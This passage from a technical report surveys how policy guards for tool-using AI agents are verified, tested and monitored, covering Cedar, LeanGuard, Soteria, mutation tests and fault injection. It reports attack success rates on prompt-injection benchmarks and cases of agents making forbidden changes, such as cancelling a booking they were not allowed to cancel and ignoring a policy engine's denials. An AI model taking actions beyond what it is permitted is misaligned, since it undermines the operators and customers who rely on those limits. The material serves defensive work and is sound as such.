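In the example, the policy passes validation and becomes active. But according to AWS's *Schema constraints*, policies can read a tool's arguments only through `context.input`. By that rule, `context.amount` doesn't exist and schema validation should reject the policy. AWS may have simplified the example, since its action name, `processRefund`, also lacks the tool prefix that AWS uses elsewhere. Developers who copy the policy should write `context.input.amount` and confirm that the policy's status is `ACTIVE`.

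The right comparison also depends on how the tool declares the amount. AWS generates the schema from the tool descriptions and translates the type `integer` to Cedar's `Long` and `number` to `Decimal`. Cedar compares decimals with named functions instead of the `>` sign:

```
context.input.amount > 1000                              // integer
context.input.amount.greaterThan(decimal("1000.0"))      // number
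```

If the tool's developer changes the type from `integer` to `number` so that the shop can refund cents, the first version no longer fits the schema. Somebody then has to revalidate the existing policies, because a `forbid` that uses the old comparison would stop working.

### How much checking agent guards need

Yu and colleagues argue that most agent guards do not need a solver. NOMOS compares the names in each rule with those in the tools' schemas, which takes milliseconds. These comparisons found every kind of structural defect the researchers observed in the airline's and the retailer's rules.

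A mismatch between the argument name in a rule and the one a tool uses can silently disable the rule. In the version of NOMOS for the AgentDojo benchmark, a predicate that forbids an action returns false if the argument it reads is missing. A rule that checks `recipient` therefore never fires for a tool that uses a different name for this argument. The compiler detects the mismatch and, where possible, substitutes a broader predicate that checks the tool's actual argument.

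The repair stopped all the harmful calls in AgentDojo's messaging tests, where 15 of 105 attack cases had previously succeeded through an executed call. But the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The broader predicate requires the user to have named every target, so it also blocks legitimate messages to people the agent finds during the task.

Simple name checks suffice for NOMOS partly because its rules are simple. Each rule refers to one predicate from a fixed list, so an author cannot combine two contradictory comparisons in a rule. However, the checks examine each rule separately. Two rules can therefore pass even if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other, which leaves the agent unable to use either tool.

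Other systems from 2025 and 2026 use more elaborate methods. According to Yu and colleagues, VeriGuard checks each generated Python function against a formal contract, which specifies what must hold before and after the function runs. If the check fails, the model revises the function. FORGE translates written policies into Datalog, a logic-based query language, and can detect contradictory or redundant rules. A system by Winston and colleagues uses a solver to check every tool call, including its actual arguments, while the agent is working. Operators therefore need to decide what happens if the solver fails or takes too long.

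*Soteria* (2026) checks an agent's whole plan before it starts. The plan can branch, with a guard on each branch, and Soteria uses Dafny to verify three things: every tool call meets the tool's preconditions, the plan cannot get stuck, and every possible path complies with the policy. For a call to tool *t* with arguments *v*, on a branch with guard *g*, it has to prove

(what is known at that point) and *g* ⇒ precondition of *t* for *v*.

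Soteria proves that at least one guard is true in every case, which shows that the plan cannot get stuck. Suppose an airline agent cancels bookings less than 24 hours old and refuses to cancel bookings more than 24 hours old. Neither guard is true at exactly 24 hours, so the check fails and the author can correct the plan before a customer reaches that case.

### LeanGuard

In November 2026, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, presented a safety layer whose policies and decision procedure are both written in Lean. A policy contains permits, requirements and forbids. LeanGuard allows a tool call if and only if

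- at least one applicable permit is true,
- every applicable requirement is true,
- no applicable forbid is true, and
- no relevant condition ends in an error.

The last line is the main difference from Cedar. If a refund has no amount and a forbid needs it, LeanGuard blocks the refund.

Rules can also refer to past events, such as by using the operator `ONCE` to require that the agent has looked up an order before it issues a refund. Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of such rules separately from the program that evaluates them, then prove that the program's result matches this definition for every rule and every sequence of events. The proof covers the complete decision, including the condition about errors. Lean checks the proofs when a developer builds the policy, so they do not slow down individual tool calls. A script also rejects any theorem that depends on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder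 for a missing proof.

Unlike Cedar, LeanGuard doesn't need differential testing against a second implementation, because it runs the same Lean definitions that the proofs are about. It still depends on Lean's compiler and on an adapter that supplies facts from the airline's or shop's database.

In tests on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard used written contracts that specify the arguments a tool accepts and the effects of calling it. LeanGuard blocks a call if the tool has no contract or if it cannot determine the call's effect from the contract. It blocked 5,792 calls for these reasons. Almost half (2,728) were general shell commands, whose effects depend on whatever the agent types. Another 1,143 were trades, most of them market orders, which have no fixed price to compare with a budget.

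Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on DTap and on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used for their gates. For τ²-bench, they wrote 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean. In the runs below, LeanGuard told the agent which rule a blocked call had violated:

| Measure | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls that changed data | at least 33 | 0 |
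| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| DTap: attacks through the user's request that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: attacks through other text that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |

The count of zero forbidden calls with LeanGuard follows from the design, because the researchers counted a call as forbidden if LeanGuard's own policy denies it. The 33 forbidden calls without LeanGuard occurred in 28 of 1,390 runs, or 2%. This is a lower bound because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had given their consent. The small drop in completed tasks with LeanGuard could be due to chance. When LeanGuard gave no reason for its denials, the completion rate fell to 68.9%, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

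Evaluation errors explain little of the large loss on DTap's ordinary tasks. Sankar and colleagues examined 1,918 cases that an agent solved without LeanGuard but not with it. In 992 of them, LeanGuard first blocked the registration of a medical patient, and in 810 it first blocked a change that nobody had authorized, because the researchers had set up the agents only to read data. The first block resulted from missing data, an unknown effect or a similar failure in only 103 cases. In the telecom tasks, which seldom require changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75%.

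The read-only setup also makes the protection look better than it would be in a working shop, where the agent needs permission to issue refunds. LeanGuard checks only tool calls. It allowed no call that changed data in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm in those attacks was in the agent's reply, such as a false statement about a bill.

### What a proof leaves uncovered

A proof about a guard takes the data that the guard receives as given. In LeanGuard's τ²-bench tests, a language model simulated the screen on which customers confirm an action, and sometimes recorded a confirmation incorrectly. One recorded approval left out the customer's payment limit. The proved decision procedure can handle such a record correctly and still allow a payment that the customer did not approve.

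A schema can become outdated while every policy still passes validation. If the refund tool's developer renames `amount` to `refund_amount` and nobody updates the schema, the validator still accepts `context.input.amount > 500`. Each refund then causes an error, and Cedar skips the `forbid`. Generating the schema from the current tool description and revalidating all policies after each change would reveal the mismatch. Checking every request against the schema can also catch it, because a call with `refund_amount` doesn't fit the old schema and the application can block the call.

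A proof of a policy engine doesn't usually cover the host code, the program that calls the engine and carries out its decision. Skyvern's browser agent ignored denials from its policy engine, and a proof of that engine would not have prevented this. LeanGuard's adapter mishandled the precision of prices, which accounted for 72 of the 1,702 calls LeanGuard stopped in τ²-bench. Because LeanGuard fails closed, the error caused needless denials instead of unchecked payments.

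The software underneath the proved code can also fail. jmason.ie (2026) quotes an account of two bugs that testers found in a program verified in Lean. One could make the program unavailable and involved a property nobody had specified. The other was a memory error in the C++ code that Lean programs depend on to run.

Finally, a rule can state the wrong policy. A telecom company's instructions required the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. From this instruction, Yu and colleagues' compiler produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The tool and the predicate both exist, and some calls make the guard true, so neither a schema check nor a search for impossible conditions would reject the rule. Testing the rule on one overdue bill would expose the mistake.

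## Testing rules and monitoring them in use

Schema checks and proofs examine a rule in general, whereas a test tries it on a particular tool call. The tester chooses the call, works out the right decision, and compares it with what the policy engine and the calling code do. Tests can therefore reveal a rule that is valid but has the wrong meaning, such as the telecom company's ban on payment requests for overdue bills. But they cover only the calls that testers thought of, so operators also need to monitor the rules while the agent is working.

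### A call that the engine must deny

If the engine allows actions by default, a test that an action is allowed passes even when the engine has no rules. For example, tests that the shop's agent can search the catalogue, look up an order and refund 100 all pass whether the refund limit works, is silently disabled, or is missing because the rule folder is empty. Every restrictive rule therefore needs at least one test call that makes its guard true and that the engine must deny.

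The test should also check which rule caused the denial. Suppose the shop forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, and the developer tests a refund of 900 on an old order. The engine denies it because of the order's age, so the test passes even if the refund limit no longer works. The developer can avoid this by using a recent order or by checking the rule name in the engine's response.

Gupta (2026), in *AgentTrustCI*, makes test cases part of the build process for agents written in Java. Each case contains a recorded run and the correct verdict. If the framework accepts a run it should reject, the test fails. Gupta wrote 25 correct runs and 30 faulty ones. Each faulty run breaks only one kind of expectation, such as which arguments a tool may receive or in what order the agent may call its tools, so if one check misses the fault, another can't hide the miss by rejecting the run.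 The framework judged all 55 runs correctly, while a simple check that the agent had given any answer caught none of the faulty ones. Since Gupta wrote both the runs and the checks, the perfect score mainly confirms that the checks work as intended.

Missing values need their own test because the framework compares an argument with a list of allowed values only if the argument is present. A rule that allows refunds in EUR and USD therefore accepts a refund with no currency, unless the rule's author separately marks the field as required.

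### A mutation test of the refund limit

A mutation test measures how well a set of tests detects faults in a rule. The developer puts one small fault into the rule and runs the tests. If at least one test fails, the set has detected the fault. If all of them pass, the same fault could get into the real rule unnoticed.

Take the rule "deny if the amount is over 500" with a default of allow, in an engine that treats a condition on a missing field as false. The table shows the engine's decisions after each of six faults, with wrong decisions in bold:

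| Fault | Refund of 100 (correct: allow) | Refund of 500 (correct: allow) | Refund of 900 (correct: deny) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name misspelt | allow | allow | **allow** |
| "over" changed to "under" | **deny** | allow | **allow** |
| 500 changed to 5000 | allow | allow | **allow** |
| deny changed to allow | allow | allow | **allow** |
| Rule deleted | allow | allow | **allow** |
| "over" changed to "at least" | allow | **deny** | deny |

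The refund of 100, which a developer would probably test first, detects one of the six faults. The refund of 900 detects five, and only the refund of exactly 500 detects the remaining one.

The test with a refund of 100 helps catch other faults, although it looks unnecessary here. If somebody changes "over 500" to "not equal to 500", the engine still allows 500 and denies 900, so only the test with 100 reveals the mistake. That test is also needed if the engine denies a call when a guard fails with an error. A misspelt field then makes the engine deny every refund, so the test with 900 passes and the test with 100 fails.

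If the limit is wrongly set to 800 instead of 500, all three tests still pass. Adding a test with a refund of 501 detects the error. If amounts are whole numbers, testing refunds of 500 and 501 detects every wrong limit, because 500 is the only limit that allows the first and denies the second.

Some changes to a rule have no effect that a test could detect. For whole amounts, "over 500" and "at least 501" lead to the same decisions, so a developer shouldn't treat missing this change as a flaw in the tests.

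A mutation test also gives misleading results if the rule is already broken. For example, if the rule misspells `amount`, raising the limit to 5000 changes no decision. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes this effect in access-control policies that language models had extracted from text. Its checks detected 915 of 918 deliberate faults, and the other three were in a part of a policy that already contained an error. In a separate run, the checks detected all 2,323 faults in correct parts. All tests should therefore pass on the unmodified rule before anyone adds faults.

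### How often ordinary tests notice a lost restriction

*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) applied this method to ten multi-agent workflows. Each workflow specifies which agent may use which tool. In one, for example, the agent that answers general questions may not change a customer's seat. The researchers created 1,084 faulty versions of the workflows and ran each test three times with GPT-4.1-mini.

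In 177 of the faulty versions, an agent could complete a call that the original workflow forbids. The researchers compared four sets of tests:

| Tests | Share of the 177 faults detected |
|---|---|
| Quick checks of the agents near the start of the workflow | 55.9% |
| One or two ordinary tasks per agent | 50.3% |
| Random tenth of the full set | 40.1% |
| Full set, with a test for every forbidden pair of agent and tool | 100% |

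The 100% was guaranteed because the researchers counted a fault only if a test in the full set could detect it. The other figures are more informative. The smaller sets had few tests that prompted an agent to do something forbidden, so they mostly found a lost restriction when the agent happened to try the forbidden call. Tests of forbidden calls also make up most of a full set, since 248 of the 403 items to test in the ten workflows were forbidden pairs.

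The smaller sets did worst, at 19% to 28%, on faults that delete a restriction. But in this setup, those faults let no forbidden call through, because an agent still cannot use a tool that nothing has explicitly allowed. The results for the 177 faults are therefore a better guide to the risk.

Each restriction in this study pairs an agent with a tool, without conditions on amounts or other arguments. No published study seems to compare firing tests, mutation tests, fault injection and monitoring on agents' guard predicates, though this experiment comes closest. Developers can avoid part of the difficulty by sending a constructed call straight to the engine, so that the result doesn't depend on whether a model proposes the call.

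*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) presents a safety layer that judges both single tool calls and sequences of calls, such as reading database records and then updating an outside service. The researchers wrote the policy in three forms: logical rules, Python code and instructions to a language model. All three gave the right decision in 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several. When the researchers removed the reasoning about sequences from the Python version, it still passed all 12 single-call scenarios but allowed four sequences that it should have blocked. Testing only single calls would therefore have missed the fault.

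Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the original score of 20 out of 20 shows that the two match. They call for rule coverage tests, mutation tests and scenarios written by independent authors. Rule coverage is the share of rules that fire in at least one test, so measuring it reveals untested rules. It is a weaker standard than mutation testing because a test refund of 900 covers the refund rule even if the limit is wrongly set to 800.

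The ToolGuardian results also show that tests need repeating when the data change, even if the rules stay the same. ToolGuardian collects facts about each tool before admitting it. When the researchers added facts from the tools' source code, the logical rules caught one more malicious tool but also rejected two harmless ones, and accuracy fell from 88% to 81%. The researchers assumed in their threat model that the rules evaluate correctly, so the study doesn't cover a crash during evaluation.

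### Fault injection

To find out what happens when a check fails, a developer has to make it fail on purpose. This is called fault injection. For the refund limit, it could work like this:

1. Replace the refund tool with a stand-in that accepts any call, moves no money and counts how often it runs.
2. Propose a refund of 900 and confirm that the engine denies it and the count stays at zero.
3. Remove the `amount` field and propose the refund again.
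4. Put the field back, but send the amount as the text `"900"`.
5. Restore the number and make the evaluator raise an exception.
6. Make the evaluator take longer than the time limit.
7. Remove all the faults and confirm that a refund of 100 goes through.

Every step with a fault needs two assertions, one about the decision and one about the tool:

```
def test_refund_without_amount():
    tool = StandInRefundTool()
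    call = {"tool": "process_refund", "order": 12345}

    decision = orchestrator.propose(call, tool)

    assert decision == "deny"
    assert tool.times_run == 0
```

The second assertion catches calling code that ignores a denial, as Skyvern's did. The first is necessary because a tool can stay idle for reasons other than a denial. A real refund tool might itself reject a call without an amount, which would hide that the engine had allowed the call.

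Steps 3 and 5 find different defects. Simulating a crash shows whether the system fails closed, but only removing the field reveals a guard that catches its own exceptions and returns false.

Arcjet's *Agent guards testing and reference* has a published list of such tests. Arcjet provides a service that checks agents' tool calls, and its list includes these cases:

| Situation | Correct result |
|---|---|
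| Allowed user and inputs | the tool runs once |
| A rule denies the call | the tool does not run |
| The same rule in trial mode | Arcjet records the result but does not block the call |
| An input is missing or has the wrong type | the check is incomplete, and sensitive tools do not run |
| The connection or the evaluation fails | the failure behaviour that the developer selected applies |

The last row depends on how the developer connects to the service. Arcjet's direct client allows the call if a check cannot finish, for instance because it exceeds the default two-second time limit. The program can detect this with `hasFailedOpen()`. Arcjet's wrappers for agent frameworks block the tool in the same situation unless the developer chooses otherwise, so a team that uses both the client and the wrappers needs to test how each handles an unfinished check.

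The choice of test software can also make a test meaningless. Arcjet supplies a test client that records each check but runs no rules and reports that it failed open. The wrappers treat this as a failed check and block the tool. A test to confirm that the refund of 900 doesn't run will therefore pass even if the shop has no refund limit. Adding a test that a refund of 100 goes through exposes the problem, because the wrapper blocks that refund too and the test fails.

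### Conformance suites

If an engine has versions in several programming languages, all of them should pass the same conformance suite, a set of cases that each contain a rule, a tool call and the result the specification requires. Because the suite checks each version against the required result, it can catch a mistake that all of them make. Differential testing misses such a mistake because it only compares the versions with one another.

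For the five versions of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a suite based on the draft specification might begin like this:

| Condition | Data in the call | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| `amount gt 500` | amount is 900 | true |
| `amount gt 500` | no amount | false, without an exception |
| `agent_id ne "admin"` | `agent_id` is null | false |
| `amount gt 500` | amount is the text `"900"` | no unhandled exception, otherwise unspecified |

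A test suite can't determine the correct result when the specification leaves it open, as with the refund in the last row. A company with agents in several languages can decide that this refund must be denied and add the case to its own suite.

A rule can also conform to a specification and still be unsafe. The second case requires the result that lets through a refund with a renamed field. The test suite should therefore cover whole decisions as well as single conditions, and the company has to rerun it after every upgrade.

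### Test cases from executable environments

Writing test calls by hand becomes slow when an agent has dozens of tools. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, generate them in simulated applications with working tools and databases that a program can reset. Their method has these steps:

1. The system starts with a template such as "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]". It selects a transfer tool, the tool's amount field and a limit of $500. The template includes a small program that compares the amount with the limit.
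2. The system describes one call that would break the rule and another that would comply.
3. A language model turns each description into a user's request.
4. An agent that has not seen the policy proposes a tool call in response.
5. The system runs the call on a freshly reset database and records what happened.
6. The program from the first step and a language model each judge whether the call complied. People then review the cases for the final tests.

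The judgment must be about the call the agent proposed, because that call may differ from the description. Running the call doesn't show whether it complied with the rule, because a transfer above the limit can succeed without an error.

The final tests contain 1,374 episodes, half of which include a violation. Every violating call uses a tool that the policy permits, so a guard can't pass by checking tool names alone. In a blind review of 100 episodes, the reviewers' judgments matched the labels in 98%.

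Shang and colleagues exclude cases from the tests when the checking program returns "unknown" because it lacks the evidence to decide. They also discard calls that fail to run. The collection is therefore likely to lack calls with missing or malformed fields, which are the most likely to disable a guard, so it can miss evaluation errors. A developer who reuses the method should keep those calls and specify what the guard should decide for each.

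A test can also miss an error if the template supplies both the shop's rule and the expected answer. If the template reads the wrong field, both contain the same mistake, and the test passes.

Shang and colleagues built the tests to train a language model as a guard, and they did not compare the model with complete rule checks. After training, the model still let a violating call run in about 8% of violating episodes and blocked 6% to 7% of harmless ones. The researchers note that complete executable checks, where they exist, can enforce a policy directly.

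### Evaluators that disagree

A test can also fail to reveal a broken rule if the developer judges the result from the wrong evidence. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, scored 2,160 runs from the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench in several ways. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, while a language model judged the conversation and the record of tool calls. The model gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged the same run twice, but it agreed with the benchmark in only 56.2% of runs.

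Two people then labelled 120 of the runs. They found 11 in which the agent had changed data although it should have left them alone, and 55 that were correct in every respect:

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes missed (of 11) | Correct runs marked as failures (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the written policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the written policy | 0 | 40 |
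| Comparison of expected and actual changes | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

In one of Im's examples, the agent cancels a booking that it was not allowed to cancel, but the conversation ends politely and the language model passes it. The comparison in the fifth row needs no model and checks only whether the task called for a change and whether the database recorded one. It finds every change that should not have happened but misses permitted changes with the wrong content. It caught 24 of the 53 runs with a wrong decision about a change. A test of a guard should likewise check the tool or the database instead of the agent's closing message.

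Im also tested three gates. A language model checked the evidence before each change, asked the agent to revise a rejected change, and stopped the run if the revision failed. Without gates, the agents made a forbidden change in 60 of 540 runs. Using all three gates did not produce a statistically significant drop in forbidden changes for either model in either domain.

Part of the explanation is that the gates had little to prevent in the retail tasks, where only 2 of 240 runs without gates made forbidden changes. The gates also worked with incomplete data. The software cut every message to 800 characters before passing it to the checking model and kept only the last 20 messages, or 8 if the text was still too long. In one retail run, the order's status began at character 950, so the model rejected a legitimate change five times, and the last gate ended the run. In another run, the messages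 in which the customer proved their identity were missing. Nearly 60% of tool results in the retail tasks exceeded 800 characters, compared with 27.5% in the airline tasks. Im traced the defect in only these two runs and did not measure how much of the overall result it explains.

These findings are limited evidence about written guards, since the gates relied on a model's judgment. On the same benchmark, Yu and colleagues' rule-based gate reduced the share of data-changing calls that broke the encoded rules from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The two studies count different things, so their numbers are not directly comparable. But a written guard that receives shortened data can fail in the same way as Im's gates. A single test with a long tool result would have revealed the problem.

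### Monitoring rules in use

Before switching a rule on, an operator can replay it over recorded tool calls and count how often it would have fired. Yu and colleagues did this with runs in which an agent without a gate had completed its task. They flag any rule that would have refused more than 90% of a tool's calls in those runs. One rule reached 95.9% during development, so it was almost certainly wrong. Replay is good at finding rules that block too much. If a rule never fires, it may be broken, or the recordings may contain no violation.

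Once the agent is live, alerts on evaluation errors give the fastest warning. With Cedar, the calling code can raise an alert whenever the diagnostics list a failed policy. Arcjet reports whether it evaluated a policy fully, partly or not at all. Its `NOT_CONFIGURED` status means that no published policy matches the call's label. This is normal for a tool without a policy, but a misspelt label produces the same status, so the operator should set an alert on it for every tool that is supposed to have a policy. Error alerts miss all guards that wrongly return false, including those that catch their own exceptions.

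Counting how often each rule fires can reveal such guards. Suppose 3% of the shop's refund requests exceed 500, and the agent handles 100 requests a day. If the requests are independent of one another, the chance that none of them exceeds the limit is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8% for one day, and 0.97²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2% for two days.

Two days without a denial are a good reason to inspect the rule. Waiting for a denial is too slow a test for rarer violations. If a rule should fire once in 10,000 calls, the chance that it never fires drops to 5% only after about 30,000 calls, or 300 days at 100 calls a day.

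Counts also change for harmless reasons, for instance when a new model stops proposing large refunds. A deleted rule produces no entries, so the operator has to compare the counts with a list of rules that should exist. A renamed field is quicker to detect by counting the refund calls that arrive without an `amount`.

A rule that seldom fires needs regular test calls in the live system. A program proposes a refund of 900 on a dummy order linked to no real account. The call takes the same path as the agent's calls, and the program raises an alert unless the refund limit denies the call and the refund tool doesn't run. A second call, for 100, should go through, which shows that the engine isn't blocking everything. In the earlier example, the shop lost 2,700 a day while its limit was disabled. With hourly test calls, the expected loss before an alert would be at most about 113.

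The table compares the three methods for an engine that skips rules that fail with an error:

| Fault | Alert on errors | Firing count | Test refund of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard raises an error on every refund | yes | yes, after a delay | yes |
| The tool renames `amount`, and the guard returns false | no | yes, after a delay | only if the test call uses the new name |
| Somebody deletes the rule | no | only with a list of expected rules | yes |
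| Somebody raises the limit to 800 | no | unlikely | no, but a refund of 501 would reveal it |
| One route to the tool skips the engine | no | unlikely | only if the test call takes that route |

The second row is easy to overlook. If a developer wrote the test call when the field was still called `amount`, the guard keeps denying the test call while allowing the agent's real refunds. Generating the test call from the tool's current description avoids this.

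For the last row, the operator can compare the rule with what the tool actually did, much as Im compared expected and actual changes. A daily search of the payment records for refunds above 500 finds every one, regardless of which route the call took or what disabled the rule. The search finds them only after the shop has paid, and this method works only for rules whose violations appear in the records.
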